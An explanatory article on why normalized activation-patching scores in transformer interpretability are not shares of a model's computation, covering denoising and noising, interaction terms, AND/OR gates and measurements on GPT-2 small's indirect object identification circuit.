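# Why normalized activation patching scores are not shares of a model's computation

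## What does a normalized patching score measure?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network affect a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and substitutes them for the corresponding activations in a run on a second input. If the output changes, the overwritten part carries information related to the difference between the two inputs. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

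Researchers usually report how far the output moved as a normalized score, where 0 is one of the two original runs and 1 is the other. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this normalization as standard. The score measures how far one substitution moved one output number, relative to the distance between the two runs. A score of 0.4 does not mean that the substituted part does 40 percent of the work, although it is easy to read it that way.

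### The parts of a transformer

Most networks researchers patch are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each component then reads the vector and adds its output to it, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier components.

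Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at that position. A head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. A researcher can replace the output of a single head or MLP layer without replacing the others, and "component" is the general term for a part that can be replaced this way.

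After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream, a step called layer norm, and multiplies the result by a matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding 1 to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

### The IOI task and the logit difference

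The next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification (IOI) and explains much of how GPT-2 small performs it. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all, which makes it small enough for exhaustive experiments.

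"Interpretability in the Wild" measures performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer (Mary, the indirect object) minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer (John, the subject). Over 100,000 IOI sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3 percent of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

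*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) prefers the logit difference to other metrics, mainly because it is a linear readout of the residual stream, apart from the layer norm. Whatever a component adds to the stream therefore adds some amount to the logit difference. By contrast, the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's also cancels the effect of any component that raises both equally, such as one that makes names in general more likely.

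### Denoising and noising

Patching needs a second prompt that does not produce the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, change the second "John" to "Mary", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", and the logit difference, still calculated as Mary minus John, becomes negative. Wang and colleagues instead put three unrelated names into the sentence, which leaves no single right answer. The model's run on the original prompt is called the clean run, and its run on the altered prompt is called the corrupted run.

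Denoising asks what a clean activation can restore. For one attention head it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but put the saved clean output in place of what the head computes this time. All later components then compute their outputs afresh from the altered residual stream.
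4. Record the new logit difference and see how far it has risen towards the clean run's value.

In noising, the researcher saves the head's output from the corrupted run, inserts it into a run on the clean prompt, and measures how far the logit difference falls. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. They warn that the two can give very different results for the same component. Zhang and Nanda's procedure is denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) says that noising is now the default way to measure a component's importance.

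In either patching direction, the patched run takes one component's output from one prompt and everything that does not depend on that component from the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues stress that the residual stream carries the other components' outputs past the patched one. The later layers therefore receive a mixture that neither prompt alone would have produced, and the score measures the model's response to that mixture.

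### The two formulas

The total gap is the metric on the clean run minus the metric on the corrupted run. Dividing the effect of a patch by the total gap gives the normalized score:

denoising score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

noising score = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean run and −1 on the corrupted run, a gap of 4. If denoising one head raises the logit difference from −1 to 1, that head's denoising score is 2/4 = 0.5. If noising a head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2, that head's noising score is 1/4 = 0.25.

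Zhang and Nanda define the normalization for denoising the same way, as the patched logit difference minus the corrupted one, divided by the clean one minus the corrupted one. They add that the result "typically lies in [0,1]". It can fall outside that range because 0 and 1 are only the scores of the corrupted and clean runs. With the numbers above, a denoised run with a logit difference of 4 would score 1.25, and one at −2 would score −0.25.

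*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how language models compare numbers, states that its score need not lie between 0 and 1. A fully effective patch is not expected to score 1, because the answer it should produce is not an answer to the clean prompt. The study divides by the total gap, which averages 10 to 13 logits, only to have a common unit for comparing different places in the model.

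A patch can also get a middling score without restoring any information about the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted run probably gives the wrong name a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that name's logit and thereby raise the logit difference. In the worked example, a patch that gave the two names equal logits would move the logit difference from −1 to 0, which would give a denoising score of 0.25. When the researcher corrupts the prompt by swapping the names, the corrupted prompt is an ordinary IOI sentence with the roles reversed. Its logit difference should be roughly the clean one with the sign flipped, so equal logits would give a score of about 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the two answers separately.

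The average score over several prompt pairs also depends on how it is computed. Suppose two prompt pairs have total gaps of 4 and 1, and a patch moves the logit difference by 1 in each. The separate scores are 0.25 and 1, and their mean is 0.625. Dividing the average effect by the average gap instead gives 1/2.5 = 0.4. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* computes the score for each example and then averages. Both methods are legitimate, so neither 62.5% nor 40% is a fixed property of the component.

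### The IOI circuit

In interpretability research, a circuit is a set of components that together carry out some behaviour. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads as the circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small and sorted them into seven groups. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, both counted from zero.

- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) act at the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
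- Backup name mover heads, eight in number, do not normally move the name to the output but take on this job when a researcher knocks out the name movers.
- Negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the logit difference.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend from the last token to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from John.
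- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and signal that the name has occurred before.
- Induction heads give the same signal by another route, through the token that follows the first "John".
- Previous token heads record, at the token after the first "John", which name came just before it. The induction heads depend on this record.

These heads carry out a short algorithm that finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. The circuit has served as a test case ever since because some of its heads depend on one another, some can take over for others, and some make the correct answer less likely, and because anyone can repeat the measurements on the model.

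Wang and colleagues also reported a percentage for the circuit as a whole. When they replaced the activations outside it with averages, the mean logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit achieved "87% of the performance" of the model. This percentage is not a normalized score as defined above, because its denominator is the full model's logit difference without the corrupted run's subtracted.

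### How a score comes to look like a share

Researchers commonly patch every head in turn and plot the scores as a heatmap, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. For GPT-2 small, the heatmap has 144 cells. Each cell shows the result of a separate experiment, and the researcher undoes each patch before making the next. The scores therefore don't divide up a single quantity as a pie chart does, although readers will naturally take them for fractions of a whole because they are numbers between 0 and 1 attached to its parts.

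The wording in papers often encourages the misreading. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) multiplies the denoising formula by 100 and calls the result percent recovery, with 100 percent for "complete restoration of clean behavior". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a score of 1 (or −1) as full recovery. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that rate answers during training, explains a normalized effect of 1.0 as "patching this component fully kills the preference". These phrases fairly describe the chosen metric's final value, but they don't mention the two runs the score is relative to, so "full" and "complete" seem to refer to the mechanism. The theory behind the method also encourages the misreading. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe patching as an application of causal mediation analysis,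 which aims to isolate how much of a total effect passes through each component, but they argue that the usual measurement does not isolate it.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) words its results more carefully, specifying what its percentages are percentages of. Its experiments used Mamba-130M, a small language model that is not a transformer but also has a residual stream, on two tasks, one of them parity (whether a count is odd or even). Patching the clean state at one position after layer 22, with one block remaining, recovered 97.5 percent "of the clean–corrupt logit gap" on parity and 98.4 percent on the other task. The state at that depth contains the accumulated output of the earlier layers, so it would be wrong to conclude that layer 22 does 97.5 percent of the computation. *Refit the Probe* concludes only that the state is close to sufficient for the readout.

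The total gap also leaves out any computation that is the same for both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. They score 0 no matter how much the output depends on them. Even a perfect division of the total gap would therefore divide only the difference between two outputs and omit much of the computation that produced them.

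*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) explicitly treats patching scores as shares of a model's computation, an interpretation that one reader doubted. The study examined how Leela Zero, an open-source Go network with 40 blocks of layers and 256 channels (separate maps of the board) in each, reads ladders. In a ladder, the attacker chases a group of stones across the board and captures it at the edge, unless one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path. Over 50 pairs of boards, the network gave the ladder move a mean log probability of −0.925 (equivalent to a probability of 39.7 percent) without a breaker and −3.375 (3.4 percent) with one.

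Du inserted activations from the run on the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one, and expressed the resulting change in log probability as a percentage of the gap between the two runs. The post explains 100 percent as "meaning that the patch is responsible for the whole effect". Patching channel 118 in the first five layers scored 79.9 percent, and the next-highest channel, 244, scored 15.7 percent.

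Patching channel 118 has this effect by replacing only 1,805 numbers, which shows that a signal about the breaker passes through a narrow place early in the network, but not that the channel does four fifths of the computation for reading ladders. Du found 154 combinations of layer and channel that were important for forming the signal, and described the flow of information through the rest of the network as very distributed. The score also depends on the scale of measurement. It is 79.9 percent on log probabilities, but if one converts the averages to plain probabilities, the patch lowers the probability of the ladder move from 39.7 percent to about 5.6 percent, which is about 94 percent of the gap.

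A commenter on Du's post asked whether a score of 100 percent would mean that the patched activation was the only relevant one. The commenter reasoned that the effects of a complete set of disjoint patches would sum to 100 percent, but if some were negative, the positive ones would sum to more than 100 percent. The objection is sound, but it assumes that the effects sum to 100 percent. Neither formula guarantees this, because each score comes from its own patched run. The commenter also guessed that large positive and large negative effects would probably not occur together. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are evidence against this guess, as are some late layers in Leela Zero that Du reported as working against the behaviour.

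## What must hold for the scores to add up to 100 percent?

The normalized scores of several components add up to 100 percent if two conditions hold. Patching all the components in the same run must close the total gap, and their effects must be additive, meaning that this joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. Patching one component at a time tests neither condition.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the joint effect of a set of activations in the same way as the effect of a single activation, except that the researcher overwrites every activation in the set.

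### Carrying the whole gap

A set of components accounts for the whole gap if the differences between the two prompts can reach the output only through that set. Heimersheim and Nanda call such a set a cross-section of the circuit. In their invented example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. Denoising that neuron alone restores the answer, because the model computed the neuron's clean output from clean versions of everything before it.

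For the IOI task, the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small together account for the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and one can show this without running the model. The two prompts contain different names, but both end in "to". Only attention heads move information between tokens, so the names can affect the last position only through the heads. If a researcher inserts every head's clean output into the corrupted run, the residual stream at the last token starts from the same encoding as in the clean run and receives the same head outputs. The MLP layers there then compute the same results, so the output is exactly the clean one.

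The same reasoning applies to noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised all 144 heads over 1,000 prompt pairs, using corrupted activations from prompts with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 3.68 on average, so 3.68 must be the total gap for those pairs. When they noised only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, which is more than the total gap.

### Two components and a product term

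The second condition can fail with only two components. Let x be 1 if the first component has its clean output and 0 if it has its corrupted one, and let y do the same for the second. Suppose that neither component feeds the other and that the output is

output = αx + βy + γxy

With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1, the four possible runs give these outputs:

| Run | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
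| First component denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second component denoised | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The total gap is 4. The first component's denoising score is 1/4, or 25 percent, and the second's is 2/4, or 50 percent. The scores sum to 75 percent, although the two components together account for the whole gap.

The missing 25 percent is γ, which appears in the output only when both components are clean, so denoising one component at a time never restores it. γ cannot be attributed to either component alone, because corrupting either one removes all of it. Noising therefore counts γ twice, and the noising scores sum to 125 percent. Some allocation rules divide γ between the two components, but the researcher has to choose the rule, because the four outputs do not determine a division.

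The formula may look like an assumption about the network, but it fits any pair of patches. Two patches produce four outputs, and a constant plus three coefficients can reproduce any four numbers. The constant is the corrupted output, which is 0 here, and γ follows from the others:

γ = (both patched) − (first only) − (second only) + (neither)

This quantity is the interaction between the two components, and their effects are additive exactly when it is zero. It can also be negative. With α = 4, β = 4 and γ = −4, the gap is still 4, but patching either component alone restores all of it, so the scores sum to 200 percent.

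Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured such an interaction in GPT-2 small on a task in which the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The metric was the average logit of the later years minus the average logit of the other years. They replaced the output of an MLP layer with its average over prompts whose first year ends in 01. Replacing only MLP 1 lowered the metric by 0.374 and replacing only MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, for a sum of 0.891. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107. The difference of 0.216 is the interaction, and it is about a fifth of the joint effect. The interaction was 0.194 when they used activations from each prompt's own corrupted version instead of averages.

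### More than two components

With three components A, B and C, the joint effect has seven terms:

joint effect = A + B + C + AB + AC + BC + ABC

Each single letter stands for the effect of one component alone, and each pair of letters stands for the interaction γ of that pair. ABC is whatever remains of the joint effect after one subtracts the other six terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version as a theorem. For a set C of components, with E(R) for the effect of patching a subset R together,

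E(C) = Σ E(i) + Σ I(T)

where the first sum runs over the single components and the second over every subset T with two or more members. The interaction of a subset is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) E(R)

with the sum running over all subsets R of T, and |T| and |R| giving the numbers of members. The proof is a matter of counting. If one adds the terms for all subsets of C, the effect of every smaller group appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, which leaves only the effect of patching all of C. The theorem therefore holds for any network, and additivity requires the interaction terms to sum to zero.

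The 26 heads in the IOI circuit form 325 pairs, 2,600 triples and 14,950 groups of four. Each group of two or more heads has its own interaction term, which makes 2²⁶ − 26 − 1 = 67,108,837 terms in total. Measuring them all takes one run for each subset of heads on each prompt pair. With 1,000 prompt pairs and 1,000 runs per second, that would take more than two years. The full set of 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to measure at any feasible speed.

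Measuring the total of the interaction terms, however, takes only one joint patch in addition to the single ones. The noising effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues list for the 26 heads sum to 5.66 logits, while noising the heads together lowered the logit difference by 4.75. The 67 million interaction terms therefore add up to −0.91. We can't infer the size of the separate terms from this total, because they have different signs. S-inhibition head 8.6, for example, has an interaction of −0.50 with induction head 5.5 and +0.63 with negative name mover 10.7.

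### Where the product terms come from

The residual stream only adds outputs, so it creates no product terms by itself. When one component feeds another, their separate effects may not add up even in a linear model, but otherwise the interactions come from the nonlinear steps.

An attention head multiplies a query vector from the current token by a key vector from each token it can attend to, which gives one attention score per token. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with single numbers, where a query of 12 and a key of 15 make a score of 180. If both numbers are 0 in the corrupted run and come from different components, denoising either component alone leaves the score at 0, while denoising both raises it to 180. In the formula above, α and β are then 0 and γ is the whole effect.

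The head then converts the attention scores into weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function, and takes a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors (the information it copies). Edin and colleagues consider three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If a researcher removes the attention score of either the first or the second token, its weight moves to the other, which has the same value, and the output remains 1. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

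Softmax also saturates. Kramár and colleagues point out that changing a single key moves its weight along an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1. So the effect of one patch on the weight depends on the weight's value after the other patches.

Layer norm makes every component's contribution depend on the size of all the others, because it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose one component contributes 3 along one direction and another contributes 4 along a perpendicular direction. The combined vector has length 5, and dividing by this length turns the contributions into 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher removes the second component, the length falls to 3 and the first component's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1, although the component itself has not changed.

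In an MLP layer, each neuron combines its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 0 if only one input is 1, and 1 if both are, so again the entire effect is γ. The MLP layers of many newer models also multiply two intermediate results. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) studies interventions that edit a model's weights instead of its activations, and describes a similar dependence between a head and the MLP layer that follows it. The MLP's input is the normalized sum that contains the head's output, so editing the head also changes what the MLP computes.

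### The choice of output metric

The measurement itself can contain the last nonlinear step. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and two patches each add 2 to the logit difference and together add 4, so their effects are additive in logits. If the logit difference is −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the clean run, the probability of the right answer is 1.8 percent in the corrupted run, 11.9 percent with either patch alone and 50 percent with both. Each patch alone raises the probability by 10.1 percentage points, but together they raise it by 48.2.

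The table shows each patch's normalized score and the sum of the two, first for this case and then for the same patches in a model whose logit difference goes from 0 to 4.

| Metric | From −4 to 0: each | Sum | From 0 to 4: each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Log probability | 57% | 114% | 84% | 168% |
| Probability | 21% | 42% | 79% | 158% |

The patches have the same effect on the logits in every cell, so the differences between the rows come entirely from the metric. When the metric is probability, the patches seem to depend on each other in the first case and to substitute for each other in the second.

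Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using the logit difference, which avoids this problem. In their experience, most patching effects are linear and additive in logits, though they note exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on how strongly the model already favours the answer. Changing the metric also doesn't remove the interactions that arise earlier, in attention, layer norm and the MLP layers.

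### How large can an interaction be?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the interaction between one component and the rest of the model. The rest means whatever reaches the residual stream without passing through the component, such as the outputs of earlier layers and of other heads in the same layer. Later layers recompute their outputs in every run and belong to neither side. The interaction combines four outputs in the same way as γ: the clean run's output, minus the output when only the component is clean, minus the output when only the rest is clean, plus the corrupted run's output.

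The limit depends on how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, how far the rest moves, and how curved the function is that turns the residual stream into the output metric. In symbols,

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in the rest, and the double bars denote size. Ψ is the function from the residual stream to the metric. Its Hessian, ∇²Ψ, is the table of its second derivatives, which measure how quickly its slope changes. H̄ is the average Hessian over the parallelogram whose corners are the states of the residual stream in the four runs. The maximum is over the same parallelogram.

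To see why, suppose we move the component a fraction s of the way from corrupted to clean, and the rest a fraction t. The component's effect is how much the output rises as s goes from 0 to 1, and the interaction is that effect at t = 1 minus the effect at t = 0. The two effects can differ only if the slope in s changes with t. The mixed second derivative in s and t measures that change, and integrating it over both variables from 0 to 1 gives the interaction. In the two-component formula, the slope in x is α + γy, which changes with y at the constant rate γ, so the interaction is γ. Khemais derives the same kind of integral for edits to the weights of two different layers.

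The interaction is zero if either side does not change, or if the function is a function of s plus a function of t. Linear functions meet this second condition, and so do some curved ones, such as s² + t². Transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that translates short programs into model weights, often meet it because Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction as large as 0.00001.

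The bound also explains why effects tend to be nearly additive when the prompts are similar. If a smaller change to the prompt halves both δ_M and δ_B, the bound falls to a quarter of its size, while the component's own effect falls only to about half.

The curvature in the bound is that of the whole network after the patch, and the patched component alone is not enough to estimate it. Zhang and Wang (2026) studied attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the output instead of running the patch, in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 percent, which was worse than making no correction.

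A numerical value for the bound is also hard to obtain. Khemais derived a related limit on how strongly an attention head's output responds to a change in one key or value, and it held at all 12 sites tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the limit applies to one layer at a time, and Khemais leaves open how to combine such limits usefully across many layers. For now, researchers have to measure an interaction to know its size.

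Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how interactions grow with distance for six heads with different roles in the IOI circuit. They moved each head's patched output gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value. The interaction was negative for the name mover 9.9 and positive for the S-inhibition head 8.6, averaging −2.28 and +1.24 logits with the outputs fully replaced, against a total gap of 3.68. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, so if a head's effect shrinks at about the same rate, moving the head only part of the way does not make its effect more nearly additive.

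Scores can add up to nearly 100 percent despite interactions this large. The denoising effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues list for the 26 circuit heads add up to 3.51 logits, about 95 percent of the total gap, yet the interaction of head 9.9 with the rest of the model is more than half the size of the gap. The total alone therefore doesn't show that the circuit is almost complete or that its heads are almost additive. To test additivity, a researcher has to patch smaller groups of heads together and compare each group's joint effect with the sum of its members' separate effects.

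## Why does a component's percentage change with the direction of the patch?

Denoising tests a component in an otherwise corrupted run, and noising tests it in an otherwise clean one. If the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is computing, the two directions give different percentages. The difference equals the interaction between the component and the rest of the model.

### The four runs

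The component and the rest (whatever reaches the residual stream without passing through the component) can each be clean or corrupted, so there are four possible runs. For head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, the last column of the table gives each run's logit difference minus the corrupted run's. These values follow from the two effects that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured for this head and the average total gap of 3.68 logits on the same 1,000 prompt pairs.

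| Run | Component | Rest | Output for head 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | 0 |
| Denoised | clean | corrupted | 2.575 |
| Noised | corrupted | clean | 3.386 |
| Clean | clean | clean | 3.68 |

Four quantities follow from these outputs:

denoising effect = denoised − corrupted = 2.575

noising effect = clean − noised = 0.294

effect of the rest alone = noised − corrupted = 3.386

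interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted = −2.281

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives clean − noised − denoised + corrupted, which is the interaction. Therefore

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The denoising effect and the effect of the rest alone both start from the corrupted run. Their sum differs from the total gap by the same interaction:

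total gap = denoising effect + effect of the rest alone + interaction

For head 9.9, this is 3.68 = 2.575 + 3.386 − 2.281. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove both equations for any single attention head or MLP layer in a transformer. They only need to cancel terms, so the equations hold exactly on every prompt pair, whatever the later layers do.

Dividing each patch's effect by the total gap gives head 9.9 a denoising score of 70 percent and a noising score of 8 percent. Both scores are correct measurements on the same prompts.

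### The names in causal mediation analysis

In causal mediation analysis, the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one is the treatment, and the component is the mediator, which passes on part of the treatment's effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect and the noising effect the natural indirect effect. The pure direct effect is their name for the effect of the rest of the model alone.

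The meaning of "natural" varies between authors. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines the natural indirect effect by holding the treatment at its reference value and giving the mediator the value it would have under treatment, which corresponds to denoising in patching. Vaidvanathan and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote and follow a later convention, because noising is more common in practice. Readers who see the term in a patching paper therefore have to check which run received the patch.

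Longer names avoid the ambiguity. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes the pure natural indirect effect from the total natural indirect effect. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) explains that only the total effect includes the interaction. The pure effect therefore corresponds to denoising and the total effect to noising.

One of Pearl's examples shows how much the scores from the two directions can differ. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. If a doctor gives the aspirin without the drug, the patient does not recover, so the aspirin scores 0 percent. Withholding the aspirin from a patient who gets the drug removes the whole benefit, so in that direction the aspirin scores 100 percent.

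### AND and OR gates

The patient's recovery works like an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Heimersheim and Nanda use the two gates to explain why the direction of a patch matters. In their hypothetical circuit, components A and B feed into C, the only component connected to the output.

Let an input be 1 when it is clean and 0 when it is corrupted. Both gates output 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, so the total gap is 1. Each of the single patches, whether denoising or noising, leaves one input clean and the other corrupted. The AND gate then outputs 0, like the corrupted run, and the OR gate outputs 1, like the clean run. The scores follow directly:

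| Gate | Denoising A | Denoising B | Sum | Noising A | Noising B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| OR | 100% | 100% | 200% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The interaction is +1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate, so its magnitude equals the total gap in both cases. The difference between the denoising and noising totals grows with the number of inputs. For a three-input AND gate, the denoising scores sum to 0 percent and the noising scores sum to 300 percent.

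A researcher who only denoises would miss both inputs of the AND gate, and one who only noises would miss both inputs of the OR gate. Patching C finds it in either direction, because everything A and B contribute passes through it. (Heimersheim and Nanda's passage on the OR gate ends by stating that denoising finds only one of the components. By the truth table, noising is the direction that does so.)

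They suggest that AND gates correspond to components in series, such as an attention head that relies on an earlier one, and OR gates to components in parallel, such as backup heads. In the two-component formula αx + βy + γxy, the AND gate has α = β = 0 and γ = 1, and the OR gate has α = β = 1 and γ = −1. Real components seldom behave as pure gates, and a network can have any values of α, β and γ.

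### The one sum that always works

A component's denoising score and the noising score of everything else always add up to 100 percent. When a researcher noises everything except the component, the component stays clean while the rest becomes corrupted. This is the same mixture as in the denoised run, so the output is the same too:

denoising effect of the component = denoised − corrupted

noising effect of the rest = clean − denoised

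When we add the two lines, the denoised output cancels, leaving clean − corrupted, which is the total gap. By the same argument, a component's noising score and the denoising score of the rest also sum to 100 percent. For example, denoising A scores 0 percent and noising B scores 100 percent in the AND gate, while in the OR gate denoising A scores 100 percent and noising B scores 0 percent.

In a transformer, the researcher has to replace the rest of the residual stream at the point where the component adds its output, then let the later layers recompute. Overwriting the other 143 heads of GPT-2 small with their saved corrupted outputs would be a different experiment, because later heads could not respond to the patched head, and the corrupted outputs of earlier heads would change the patched head's input.

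Pearl proved the identity in 2001 in terms of treatments and mediators. He showed that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Pearl concedes that this relationship looks strange, but shows that in a linear model it becomes the familiar sum of direct and indirect effects, because reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect.

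Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a component's sufficiency to restore a behaviour (measured by denoising) and its necessity to maintain it (measured by noising) are usually not complements. The identity implies that the complement of a component's sufficiency is the necessity of everything else. For head 9.9, a denoising score of 70 percent means that corrupting everything else would remove only 30 percent of the gap. A noising score of 8 percent means that everything else, without the head's clean output, restores 92 percent.

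These figures are not shares of a whole. Denoising each gives head 9.9 a score of 70 percent and the rest 92 percent, which add up to 162 percent. Noising each gives 8 and 30 percent, which add up to 38 percent. The two scores add up to 100 percent only when we denoise one and noise the other, and then they measure different things.

Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, objects to mixing directions in this way. Some statisticians define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, so that the two always add up to the total. Pearl points out that this indirect effect describes a change in the opposite direction from the total and direct effects, which makes it hard to compare what the mediator transmits with what bypasses it. He interprets the result of the subtraction as how much of the response is owed to the mediator, and his own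 indirect effect as how much of the response the mediator explains. The two are equal in models without interactions.

### The same heads in both directions

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using the corrupted prompts with unrelated names. The table gives five heads' average effects in logits, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

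| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | 0.294 (12th) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −0.473 (142nd) | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.082 (2nd) | +1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.214 (1st) | +1.236 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 (143rd) | −0.828 (143rd) | +0.021 |

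Head 9.9 appears more than a hundred times as important as head 5.5 under denoising, but only about a quarter as important under noising. Switching from denoising to noising raises head 5.5's score from less than 1 percent of the average gap to 29 percent, and head 8.6's from slightly below 0 to 33 percent.

Much of this difference comes from what the heads do. Heads 5.5 and 8.6 help steer the name movers away from John. Restoring one of their outputs in a corrupted run still doesn't let the name movers copy "Mary", because the corrupted prompt does not contain that name. In the clean run, "Mary" is there to copy, and without these heads the name movers are more likely to pick the wrong name. The heads' contribution is almost entirely an interaction effect, like that of an input to an AND gate, which matters only when the other input is present.

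A name mover writes the name to the output more directly, so patching its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference. Removing one name mover, head 9.9, from a clean run lowers the logit difference only slightly because the other heads preserve most of it.

For head 9.6, even the sign depends on the direction. Restoring its clean output in the corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 1.085, but removing that output from the clean run (noising) also raises it, by 0.473. The head therefore looks like one of the most helpful in the model under denoising alone and one of the most harmful under noising alone. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a similar reversal in medicine, where alcohol consumption appeared to cause infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and to prevent it in older ones.

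The direction of the patch does not always matter. Head 11.10 lowers the logit difference by about the same amount in both surroundings, and its normalized scores are −23 percent and −22 percent.

The sign of the interaction roughly indicates how a head relates to the rest of the model. It is negative for all three name movers, as in an OR gate, and positive for the S-inhibition, duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, as in an AND gate. But it is also positive for the negative name mover 10.7, whose effect is −1.614 when denoised and −1.249 when noised. The sign is positive here because the head's effect is less negative in the clean run, which neither gate describes.

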